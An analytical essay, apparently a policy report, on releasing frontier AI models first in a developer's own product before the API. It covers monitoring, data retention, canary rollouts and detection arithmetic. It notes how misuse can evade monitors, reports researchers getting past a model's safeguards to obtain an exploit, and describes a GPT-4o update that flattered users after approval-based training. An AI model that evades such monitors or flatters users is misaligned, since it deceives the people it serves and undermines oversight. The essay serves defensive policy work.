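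For API customers, the nearest equivalent is an optional identifier for each end user, which OpenAI calls a safety identifier. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells customers to create it by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a string that doesn't show the original. If a user appears to be breaking the rules, OpenAI may delay the answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it can block that identifier from its models entirely, and it currently can't unblock one.

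This closes much of the gap with Codex. But OpenAI gets only a pseudonym, while its customer may have the person's name and bank card details. Someone who uses two companies' coding agents will probably appear to OpenAI under two identifiers. A blocked user can return with a new account unless the customer prevents it.

The bigger weakness is that OpenAI only recommends the identifier. It could require one for each new model, and selling through intermediaries needn't prevent this. Vercel, whose gateway gives software developers access to many companies' models, already lets them pass safety identifiers along with requests to GPT-6 Astra. As long as the identifier remains optional, OpenAI knows more about who is using Codex than about who is using another company's agent, because Codex users log in. But a login can work with any harness.

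### How long the developer can keep what it sees

A developer may be able to check a request when it arrives but not the next day. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can include an API customer's prompts and the model's responses. Only customers OpenAI approves can use zero data retention, which keeps that content out of the logs, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI's automated checks still run while the model handles these customers' requests, but its investigators can't read the exchange afterwards unless the customer shares it.

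This makes slow or scattered misuse harder to find. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company currently checks each of these customers' interactions separately. Someone who repeatedly probes the safeguards, works through several accounts or disguises an attack as routine research may look harmless in any single interaction.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a remedy, Private Safety Processing. The content stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and report only the category and severity of a problem to OpenAI. OpenAI's documentation now lists this as an option for customers. OpenAI also reserves the right to end zero data retention for a particular model and customer, after written notice, when reasonably necessary to investigate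 or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

Anthropic began with a stricter rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept 30-day data retention. Anthropic applied the same rule to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, with exceptions only where it expressly authorised them. Because the rule is tied to the model, it also covers customers who get these models through other companies' clouds.

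Anthropic softened this later in September. Under its new system, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage and have only automated systems review them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Eligible customers have zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until they get the new system.

Anthropic listed business customers with zero data retention in Claude Code among those affected by the original rule, alongside API and cloud customers. The rule changed nothing for individual subscribers, because Anthropic already kept their data. With older models, a company with zero data retention in Claude Code could leave Anthropic with less to review than an ordinary API customer would. How far back a developer can look depends on its contracts, and releasing a model first in its own product helps with this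 only if most users there have accepted data retention.

### What happens after a warning in Codex and in the API

OpenAI's documentation on cybersecurity checks states that the safeguards in the API "differ from those used in Codex". Most of the differences are in how OpenAI responds to what it detects.

| Situation | Codex | API |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries a risky action | OpenAI's sandbox and approval rules can block it or ask the user | The customer has to build its own limits |
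| Astra's monitor raises a concern | The task pauses, and the user may be able to review it and continue | The conversation ends with an error, or the customer only gets an alert |
| A cyber or biology request to GPT-5.6 needs another check | The user sees a notice and may be offered a weaker, faster model | The request takes longer |
| Suspicious cyber activity continues | OpenAI runs extra checks on the account | OpenAI can suspend one end user or the whole organisation |

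OpenAI has changed how Codex handles flagged requests. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI rerouted them to the less capable GPT-5.2 and displayed a notice (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*). With GPT-5.6, it began leaving the choice of a weaker model to the user.

OpenAI tells customers who use the API for sensitive cyber work to check every proposed tool call against what they have authorised, keep audit logs, and refuse the action if the check isn't working. It treats these measures as separate from its own API safeguards, so it may not know whether a customer has followed the advice.

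The pause in Codex could give OpenAI information that it doesn't get from the API. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned before the launch that the monitor would sometimes stop legitimate work. When a Codex user reads the findings and lets the agent continue, they are in effect reporting a false alarm, and if they leave it stopped, they may have confirmed a fault. In the API, the conversation is over, so no user makes that decision. OpenAI doesn't say that it uses these decisions to adjust the monitor. But a developer that needed to calibrate a new safeguard would have good reason to start in its own product, where thousands of users could show it which warnings were wrong.

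Not every Codex or ChatGPT user gets this advantage. On mobile, and for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI may be unable to give a detailed explanation, in which case the user also can't resume the task.

User reports are a weaker reason to start with the developer's own product. OpenAI lets people give a response a thumbs-down if they think they were wrongly blocked, and says this helps improve its systems. But it also advises API customers to give their own users an easy way to report problems and to have a person read the reports. A contract could require those customers to forward relevant reports to OpenAI.

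### Subscriptions in other companies' clients, and scripts in Codex

People who get a new model through Codex can also use it in other tools. Willison ran GPT-5.5 from his own tool on launch day. OpenAI's Romain Huet had written on 30 March 2026 that the company wanted people to use Codex and their ChatGPT subscriptions "wherever they like", and he named several other companies' programming tools, including Claude Code. His colleague Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, later confirmed that OpenAI officially supported this use of subscriptions, although Anthropic had blocked OpenClaw from using Anthropic subscriptions.

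When someone uses a subscription this way, OpenAI can still identify the account, because the client uses the subscriber's login. It also has the model's reasoning, which its servers produce, and most command results, which the client has to send back for the agent to continue.

OpenAI loses more of the other signals. It can link the requests in a session only if the client keeps the conversation together in a way OpenAI recognises. Approvals and interruptions happen in somebody else's software and reach OpenAI only as traces in later requests, if at all. OpenAI can't inspect the client's sandbox or be sure the client has one. A user who notices a fault may well report it to whoever made the client. OpenAI has a better idea of who the user is than it would from an ordinary API request, but it learns little else that such a request wouldn't show.

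The loss may be smaller with some of the tools Huet named. OpenAI publishes the code for Codex's command-line version and for a server component, so another company's editor could run Codex inside its own interface and keep more of these signals. But users can also alter the published harness on their own computers, so OpenAI can't depend on client telemetry from users who want to hide what they're doing. Such data is better for finding a model's mistakes among honest users than for catching attackers.

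People can also run Codex itself without watching it. Vaughan covers running it from scripts and in automated systems that build and test software. Nobody is there to approve a command, interrupt the agent or report a problem, so OpenAI loses these signals even though the user is still in its product. Anthropic's figures on approvals and interruptions come only from interactive sessions, so they don't describe this kind of use. If someone runs Codex with an API key instead of a ChatGPT login, OpenAI handles the monitor's alerts as it does for other API traffic.

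Scripting also weakens the argument for delaying the API to prevent bulk automation, the worry Fortune reported about GPT-5.3-Codex. Users can already automate the model by scripting Codex, up to their subscription's usage limit. Keeping the API closed mainly stops people who need more volume than that.

A developer that used a first-party stage for monitoring would itself record users' approvals and interruptions, and would count scripted runs separately. It would also keep the new model inside its own harness during that stage, which OpenAI didn't do with GPT-5.5.

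## Deciding how large and how long the stage must be

A first-party stage can reveal a fault only if people use the model enough to trigger it and the developer then notices. The amount of use needed depends mainly on how rare the fault is. Software companies have long dealt with the same problem when updating ordinary programs, and their methods are a good standard for judging a first-party stage.

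### Canaries, rings and shadow runs

In a canary release, engineers send a small share of a service's traffic to the new version (the canary) while the rest stays on the old one (the control). Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from one of the company's books on running reliable services, gives an example in which the new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of those requests, so 1% of all requests fail. A 1% failure rate can be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors, so the engineers have to count errors separately for each version.

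Both versions run at the same time because usage changes from hour to hour and day to day. If engineers compare a new version on Monday with the old one on Sunday, any difference they find may only reflect the change from weekend to weekday usage. Google therefore warns against before-and-after comparisons.

The engineers also choose their measurements in advance and decide which values are acceptable. Google recommends using perhaps a dozen at most, chosen for how well they indicate problems that users would notice. A shorter list also produces fewer false alarms. With twelve independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good release has a 46% chance of setting off at least one.

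Once the limits are set, software can enforce them. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared Google system that automatically analyses a change during rollout. Depending on the result, the change may proceed, be rolled back or wait for a human. Microsoft's *Announcing service monitor alliances for Azure Deployment Manager* describes a tool that automatically stops a rollout when a service reports unacceptable health signals.

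Google sets no fixed length for a canary but says it should last long enough to receive a representative mix of requests and include busy hours. For slow jobs such as video encoding, it should last at least as long as one whole job. Agents can be slow too, and if the stage is shorter than their longest jobs, the developer won't see how those jobs end. A few Claude Code turns last more than 45 minutes, and OpenAI has built a model to work unattended for much longer.

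Microsoft often widens a release through rings, which are successive groups of users. Microsoft's *Safe deployment practices* gives the example of a major team with five:

- Ring 0 is the company's own staff, who find most of the bugs that affect users.
- Ring 1 is customers who use many parts of the product, including parts the team doesn't test extensively.
- Ring 2 is public accounts, ideally free ones, which expose problems of scale.
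- Ring 3 is large internal accounts and European customers.
- Ring 4 is everyone else.

The team waits for a "bake time" between rings. Microsoft considers 24 hours enough for most faults to appear, provided they include a full business day for services that are busiest during business hours. The team picks each ring's members to cover something the earlier groups missed, rather than assigning people at random, so a first-party stage is closer to a ring than to a true canary.

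Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, goes further. According to Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices*, it tries changes in canary regions, where it invites some outside customers so that usage resembles that of ordinary regions. A pilot phase then adds more varied hardware. A central policy sets the waiting times and health signals, so the engineers who wrote a change can't decide how fast it spreads.

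App stores offer a simpler version. Apple lets a software company release an update over seven days to a growing random share of users with automatic updates: 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%. The company can pause the release as often as it likes, for up to 30 days in total. But anyone can download the update manually from the first day, so the schedule protects only people who wait for the automatic update. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* describes a similar system for Android, also with random selection. That system doesn't cover an app's first publication, when the other users would have no earlier version to keep.

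A shadow run exposes no users to the new version. Engineers send it copies of live requests and throw its responses away. Google calls this traffic teeing and warns that it works less well when the system's actions change what happens next. That is a serious problem for agents, because their later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. A shadow agent gets stuck unless someone runs its commands, but running them on the real system may delete or send something twice. A disposable copy of the user's project would solve part of this, though a developer can't copy every website and account that an agent might use.

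Shadow runs are much better suited to safeguards, because a classifier only reads traffic. A developer could run a new API safeguard on existing API traffic without blocking anything and count how often the safeguard would have been wrong. The developer wouldn't need a first-party stage for this, although a stronger model may attract requests that differ from the existing traffic.

Gradual release prevents some harm in ordinary software. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. That is a large reduction for a precaution that takes fairly little effort, but by that estimate most incidents would still happen.

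### What skipping the steps cost CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Its software, Falcon, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services.

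According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company already released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage the release of the small files that specify which suspicious behaviour Falcon looks for. It wanted to distribute those quickly as threats changed, and it regarded them as configuration data, not code.

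CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July crash to a new type of detection rule, introduced in February, that had 21 fields although Falcon supplied only 20 values. The tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing one. The first four rules sent to customers also accepted any value there, and all of them worked. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value in that field, which made Falcon read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

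If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of those machines and stopped when they went offline, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company concluded that it should have staged these files as well, and added a canary, successive rings and a waiting time after each. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, use rings and monitor the results.

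The fault behind the CrowdStrike outage was about the easiest kind for a canary release to catch, because it struck quickly and a crashed computer is hard to mistake for anything else. Misuse of an AI model is usually rarer, slower and more ambiguous. AI developers could still repeat CrowdStrike's mistake of staging the changes it considered software but exempting those it considered data. For example, they could stage a new model carefully and then change its instructions, permissions or classifiers for everyone at once.

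CrowdStrike learned nothing about the 21st field from four successful deployments, because none of them had used it. A developer could learn just as little from millions of uneventful Codex sessions about something that people do only through the API.

### How a first-party stage differs from a canary

| | Canary or phased update | First-party stage |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the new version | A random sample | People who use the product and choose the model |
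| Whom the developer can compare them with | Similar users still on the old version | People who chose to stay with the old model, or users from an earlier month |
| Size on the first day | 1% of automatic updates on Apple's schedule | Possibly every paying customer |
| What changes when access widens | More people get the same thing | The model enters other companies' harnesses |
| Typical warning signs | Crashes, errors and delays | Harmful actions and misuse, which somebody has to interpret |
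| What stops it | Limits chosen beforehand, which software can enforce | Whatever the developer has decided, if it has decided anything |

Self-selection makes comparisons unreliable. People who switch to a new coding model on its first day may be more experienced than those who don't, and they may give it harder work. If the agent then deletes more files, the cause could be a worse model or riskier tasks.

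Microsoft treats letting users opt in as a legitimate way to limit exposure, since users can judge for themselves how much risk to take. That is reasonable when a new feature might crash the user's own program, but it is a poor defence of releasing a model that is good at hacking, because the victims of an attack would not have opted in.

A developer could fix the comparison without making the stage much longer. Many users take whatever model the product offers by default. The developer could give a random half of them the new model for a week and leave the other half on the old one. This would work for measuring the agent's own mistakes, which happen to ordinary users. It would reveal less about attackers, who would pick the stronger model themselves.

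The change of harness is a harder problem. Apple's last 50% of users get the same app as its first 1%, but an API customer gets the model without the developer's instructions, tools and sandbox. The developer could run a canary in the API by opening the model to a random 1% of customers. However, some customers would gain an edge over their competitors, a single customer might have millions of users, and an attacker could open many accounts to improve the odds of selection. The developer could reduce all three problems by drawing only from established customers and capping their use. A small API canary would still test the API more directly than any amount of time in Codex.

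### How many sessions it takes to see a rare event

The inputs in all the calculations below are illustrative, because developers' real rates are mostly unknown.

Let p be the chance that a session contains a certain harmful event, and r the chance that the developer notices the event if it occurs. Each session then has a chance of p × r of producing a detection. If sessions are independent, the chance that n of them produce no detection is (1 − p × r)^n, which is very close to e^(−n × p × r) when p × r is small. For a 95% chance of at least one detection, this has to equal 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the number of sessions needed is

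n ≈ 3 / (p × r)

Suppose the event happens in 1 session in 100,000 and the developer notices half the cases. The developer then needs 3 / (0.00001 × 0.5) = 600,000 sessions. The time this takes depends on how heavily the product is used.

| How often the event happens | Sessions needed if r = 0.5 | At 20,000 sessions a day | At 2 million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 60,000 | 3 days | 43 minutes |
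| 1 in 100,000 | 600,000 | 30 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 6 million | 300 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 60 million | 8 years | 30 days |

A very short stage can therefore be useful. A developer with 2 million sessions a day could learn a good deal in the one day that separated GPT-5.5's two releases, if the faults it was looking for appeared immediately. A developer with 20,000 sessions a day would need 100 days to gather the same evidence.

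The same formula gives an upper limit on the event's rate when the developer finds nothing. If it finds nothing in 600,000 sessions and r is 0.5, it can be 95% confident that the event happens less often than 1 time in 100,000. If r is only 0.05, that limit rises to 1 in 10,000. The developer can estimate r by planting staged incidents among real sessions and counting how many its monitoring finds.

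The formula also implies that a stage with n = 3 / (p × r) sessions will contain n × p = 3 / r events on average, however rare the event is. With r at 0.5, that is six. If the developer stops at the first detection, about two events will still have happened on average. This may be acceptable if the event is a deleted folder that the user can restore, but not if it is an attack on a hospital, so the developer has to deal with the worst hazards before the stage begins, through tests, restrictions and vetted access.

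Often the developer already knows that something goes wrong occasionally and wants to know whether the new model does it more. This takes far more data than seeing a single case. Suppose the old model's rate of recorded faults is 1 in 10,000, and the developer wants an 80% chance of noticing if the new model's rate is 2 in 10,000, using a standard two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of sessions needed for each model is about

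n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80%. This works out at about 235,000 sessions for each model, or 470,000 altogether. At 20,000 sessions a day, split evenly, the test would take more than three weeks.

When the rate of a rare fault doubles, the formula reduces to about 23.5 / p₁ sessions for each model, where p₁ is the old model's rate. If that rate is 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 2.35 million sessions with each model. A first-party stage that lasts a few days in a small product can't provide enough sessions to show whether a new model is twice as likely as the old one to do something that rare.

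### When nearly every alarm is false

The calculations so far assume that the developer recognises every true detection. Suppose a monitor checks 10 million sessions, of which 100 contain real misuse. It flags 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That produces 80 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only 1 flag in 126 is real.

If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each flag, reading them all takes 2,520 hours, or 315 eight-hour days. Counting the flags without reading them wouldn't reveal the 80 real cases, because the number of false alarms typically rises or falls by about 100 by chance.

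A team that can read only one flag in ten, chosen at random, will find about 8 of the 100 cases. In the formula for rare events, r then falls from the monitor's 0.8 to 0.08, and the number of sessions needed for a 95% chance of a detection rises from 375,000 to 3.75 million. A developer that reports only its monitor's detection rate leaves out the share of flags that people read, which is also needed to calculate r.

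A second automated check can help a lot. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and clears 99% of the false ones, reviewers are left with about 172 flags, of which 72 are real. This holds only if the two checks make different mistakes. When both flag ordinary security research as an attack, the second clears few of the first one's false flags.

Larger stages therefore need more reviewers as well as more users. Opening a model to every paying customer on the first day quickly gives the developer the sessions it needs, but may overwhelm its reviewers for weeks. It is better to start with a small group, use the false alarms from their sessions to adjust the monitor, and add users when the reviewers can keep up.

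### Where the arithmetic fails

Sessions aren't independent, because one person's sessions tend to resemble each other, and some Claude Code users in Anthropic's study had 750 of them. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of sessions per user and ρ measures how alike one user's sessions are, from 0 to 1. With 30 sessions per user and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.9, so the 235,000 sessions needed to detect a doubling become more than 900,000. A stage with many users therefore provides more information than one in which a few users produce the same number of sessions.

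Attackers can also wait for the API to open. Someone who wants to automate attacks at scale has little reason to try it in Codex first, so p may be close to zero during the stage and jump afterward. The developer would then see a clean record in Codex whether or not its API safeguards worked. I think this is the most serious weakness of the approach, because a longer stage wouldn't fix it.

Some harms surface late. A stolen password may cause no visible damage for weeks, and a subtle security hole in code may go unnoticed for longer. If each harm takes three weeks to come to light, only harms from the first nine days of the 30-day stage can be detected before it ends. At 20,000 sessions a day, that reduces the number of sessions whose harms can be detected in time from 600,000 to 180,000, and the chance of catching anything falls from 95% to 59%.

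Other uses, such as the laboratory work that Anthropic found on its API, rarely or never appear in a coding product. Like the 21st field in CrowdStrike's update, they can go untested in the first stage, so the developer has to test them separately.

The count also loses much of its value if the developer changes the model, its instructions or its safeguards partway through, because the earlier sessions are evidence about a different system. A developer that expects to make many adjustments should make them early, with few users, and start counting afterwards.

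### A model set of widening conditions

A condition for widening the release needs a limit with a known chance of error. In *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, Alenezi (2026) calls a release gate statistically sound at a given level, such as 5%, if a system that fails the specification has at most that chance of passing. The rule "open the API after 600,000 sessions with no detected event" is sound at 5% for events that occur at a rate of at least one per 100,000 sessions, again with r at 0.5.

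That rule would also fail a model ten times safer than the limit 26% of the time, because a single detection is enough to fail. If the developer allows one detection and raises the minimum to 950,000 sessions, the chance of passing a bad model stays at 5%, while the safer model passes 92% of the time. The developer needs to choose the rule beforehand, because a company that has just seen its first incident will be tempted to decide that one is acceptable.

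A developer that expects 200,000 sessions a day might write the following before releasing a coding model with strong hacking skills. The numbers are illustrative.

| Hazard | Minimum evidence before general API release | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent destroys data or leaks secrets without permission | 950,000 sessions with people present, each followed by a week for late reports | At most one confirmed serious case |
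| The agent goes wrong during very long jobs | 3,000 finished jobs, each reviewed in full | No serious case |
| API users automate attacks | 60 staged attacks through the API, from several outside harnesses and many accounts | The developer identifies and blocks the attacker every time |
| The API brings uses that the product lacks | Two weeks of access for a random 1% of established API customers | No serious case, and no unread flags |

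The same reasoning sets the limits for long jobs and staged attacks. If reviewers would catch every serious fault and find none in 3,000 long jobs, we can be 95% confident that such faults occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 jobs. If the safeguards stop all 60 staged attacks, we can be equally confident that they stop at least 95% of similar attacks. Real attackers may be more inventive than the testers, so 60 staged attacks is a minimum.

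A named person outside the product and sales teams should make the decision, for the same reason that Azure doesn't let engineers set the pace of their own changes. This person could stop the release at any time without anyone else's approval, but would have to record the evidence for each condition before opening the API. The company's leadership could overrule the decision only in writing and with a published reason.

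There should be a narrow exception for urgent fixes. Azure can send a change everywhere at once to close an extremely critical vulnerability, and Microsoft says it does so very rarely. CrowdStrike had in effect made this its normal procedure for a whole class of files. A developer could let an emergency safeguard skip the stages but require any change that gives the model new abilities to go through them.

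At 200,000 sessions a day, the developer would have its 950,000 sessions in about five days. Waiting for late reports would take until day 12, and a two-week trial with the API sample would end on day 26. The developer could then promise a decision by day 30. For a product this popular, most of the time goes to waiting for reports of slow harms and running the API trial.

The developer should have to decide by day 30 whether to open the API. If the API opened automatically on that date, the conditions would be pointless. If the model hadn't passed, the developer would have to say which condition it had failed and set a new date, or else withdraw the model. Without a deadline, a company could keep the model exclusive to its own product indefinitely by never finishing the tests.

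### What the EU Code and the developers ask for

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) lists staged access as one example of a safety measure for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models. Developers could, for instance, limit API access to vetted users or expand access gradually based on monitoring after release. The Code doesn't mention releasing a model first in the developer's own product. Its nearest example is the API limit, which restricts access based on who the customer is.

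The Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, but companies may show compliance in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

Companies that sign the Code accept several duties that resemble parts of the model conditions. They must define measurable levels of risk, leave a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must re-evaluate the model at set trigger points, which may include changes in user access, and their monitoring must cover their own products. But the AI Office sets no minimum number of sessions and no deadline for a stage. Signatories must also complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the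 market, so they can't use a public first-party stage to find out whether its risks are acceptable in the first place.

One of the Code's reporting duties could be especially useful here. Signatories must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering a model safe would no longer hold. A developer that relies on its own sandbox would have to consider what happens when the model runs in a harness without one. Such a description would come close to a widening condition, though the report goes to the AI Office and the public may see only a summary.

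METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might turn the Code into a policy. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it for an imaginary developer. The developer would run quick evaluations before giving new teams access to a model or giving the model new tools. It would repeat its full risk assessment after any material change in the model's "affordances", which include the number of users, the lack of oversight and the ability to run many copies. Opening an API can change all of these. Once a model passed a certain threshold, users would also have to pass identity checks to access its advanced hacking abilities. METR says the document is not a recommendation, and its opening sections don't set a minimum amount of use for each step.

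OpenAI's public statements about its own releases have been much looser. It has promised wider access within days or weeks without setting a test that the model could fail. To turn its explanation for GPT-5.5 into a condition for opening the API, OpenAI would have had to say how well each of the API's safeguards must work. Its risk ratings can't serve as that condition, because a model rated High in Codex is still rated High in the API.

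## Checking what can be rolled back

Even a developer that has met all its conditions for widening access will sometimes release something faulty and have to roll it back. This is easier in some ways while only the developer's own product depends on the new model, which is one argument for the first-party stage. The developer can give product users a working replacement sooner than API users, and fewer people lose something they have built. Switching the model off takes about as long in either place.

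How much the product helps depends on what has to be undone. In the table below, system instructions are the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request.

| What has to be undone | In the first-party product | In the API | Is the product faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer moves users back to the old one | The developer can switch it off, but customers have to choose and test a replacement | For replacing it, yes; for switching it off, hardly |
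| The harness version | The developer publishes a corrected version, which users may have to install | Each customer corrects its own harness | Yes |
| The system instructions | The developer can change those on its servers at once | Customers write most of them | Yes |
| The safeguards | The developer changes them on its servers | The same | No |
| One user's access | The developer limits the account | The developer may have to limit the whole organisation if it can't identify the user | Often |
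| Actions an agent has taken | The harness may have kept copies of files | The customer's harness may have done so too | Only where copies exist |
| Outputs users have copied | Nobody can take them back | Nobody can take them back | No |

### How long five faults lasted

Three company accounts give clear dates for the events they describe: OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

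| Fault | Reached users | When the developer knew | Reversed | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A GPT-4o update flattered users | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | 28–29 April | About 5 days |
| Claude Code made models reason less by default | 4 March 2026 | Users complained soon afterwards | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Anthropic needed over a week to confirm the cause | 10 April | 15 days |
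| Claude Code limited the length of replies | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April | 4 days |
| Researchers got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards | 9 June 2026 | By 12 June | Model withdrawn 12 June, back on 1 July | 3 days |

None of these developers reversed a fault within a day of releasing it. The API delay for GPT-5.5 was one day, so faults like these would probably have reached API customers before OpenAI could reverse them.

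### The GPT-4o update

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered ChatGPT users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI noticed the problem on a Sunday and changed the system instructions late that night, which removed much of it. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

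Being able to change the instructions quickly is an advantage of a first-party product. OpenAI could reduce the harm for all its users within hours, before it had restored the old model. It couldn't have done this for software whose instructions other companies had written.

But OpenAI spent most of the five days finding out that it needed a rollback. It had missed several warning signs before the release. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The results of OpenAI's required pre-release tests looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the update. OpenAI followed the trial results over the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

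The trial was in effect a canary release, but OpenAI measured the wrong things. It judged the trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It had also begun using the thumbs ratings as a reward in training, and it believes that this and its other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Approval ratings are a poor way to detect sycophancy in a model that has learned to win approval, so a longer trial with the same measurements would probably have been just as reassuring.

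OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let its testers' concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback.

### When the harness is at fault

All three Claude Code faults were in the harness. The API was unaffected, so returning users to an older model would have fixed nothing.

Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests suggested that the change would make Claude only slightly less intelligent. Users disagreed, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, so Anthropic eventually restored the old default.

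The reasoning was deleted because of a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save money and time. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had done things and repeated itself. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce.

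The third fault came from one added instruction, which limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. When Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Each fault affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. On 14 April, Fortune reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic introduced the word limit two days later, while it was still investigating.

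It released that limit alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone who noticed worse code that week could easily have blamed the model. The same confusion is likely in a first-party stage, because developers adjust the harness for each new model and, with the API closed, have no ordinary API traffic for comparison. They could reduce the confusion by giving a few users the new model in the old harness and a few others the old model in the new harness.

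Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version the public gets. It will also test every change to Claude Code's system instructions on each model. Changes that might make Claude less capable will get a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

### Pulling Fable 5 from the API and the clouds

Three days after Claude Fable 5 became available through the API and several companies' cloud platforms, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality as people used the models, so it cut off everyone.

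Anthropic posted notice of the suspension at 00:50 UTC, about three and a half hours after the directive arrived, according to IsDown (2026), a site that collects outage notices. The suspension covered the Claude app, the API, Claude Code and Anthropic's Cowork agent (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

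Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 everywhere it was sold is strong evidence that a developer can pull a model after API customers have it. The withdrawal took much less time than OpenAI needed to restore the old GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI had the harder job because it had to give everyone a working replacement, but if a model is dangerous, the urgent step is switching it off.

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that such a narrow finding shouldn't lead to the recall of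 a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

If Anthropic's tests are right, its argument about this finding is convincing. But the tests don't show how much more Fable 5 could do for someone who found a broader way around the safeguards. Anthropic said nobody had found one by the time the model returned.

The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no common scale for rating such findings. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a bypass on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A developer could use these scores to decide in advance which findings call for a better safeguard and which call for withdrawing the model.

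Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products and API on 1 July, after about 18 days. For the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, Anthropic promised only to restore it as quickly as possible.

A first-party stage wouldn't have prevented any of this, because the directive applied to all access and the researchers could have tried their prompts in Claude Code. But the stage would have reduced the disruption, because API customers wouldn't have had the model yet.

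### Customers who have built on a fixed version

An API customer's software specifies a model in each request, often a dated version such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. If the developer leaves dated versions unchanged, customers who use them avoid faulty updates like GPT-4o's. But when the developer withdraws a version, software that requests it stops working. *Claude Fable 5 went offline in 72 hours*, a guide for programmers, warned that requests for Fable 5 would fail even if retried, and recommended switching to Opus 4.8.

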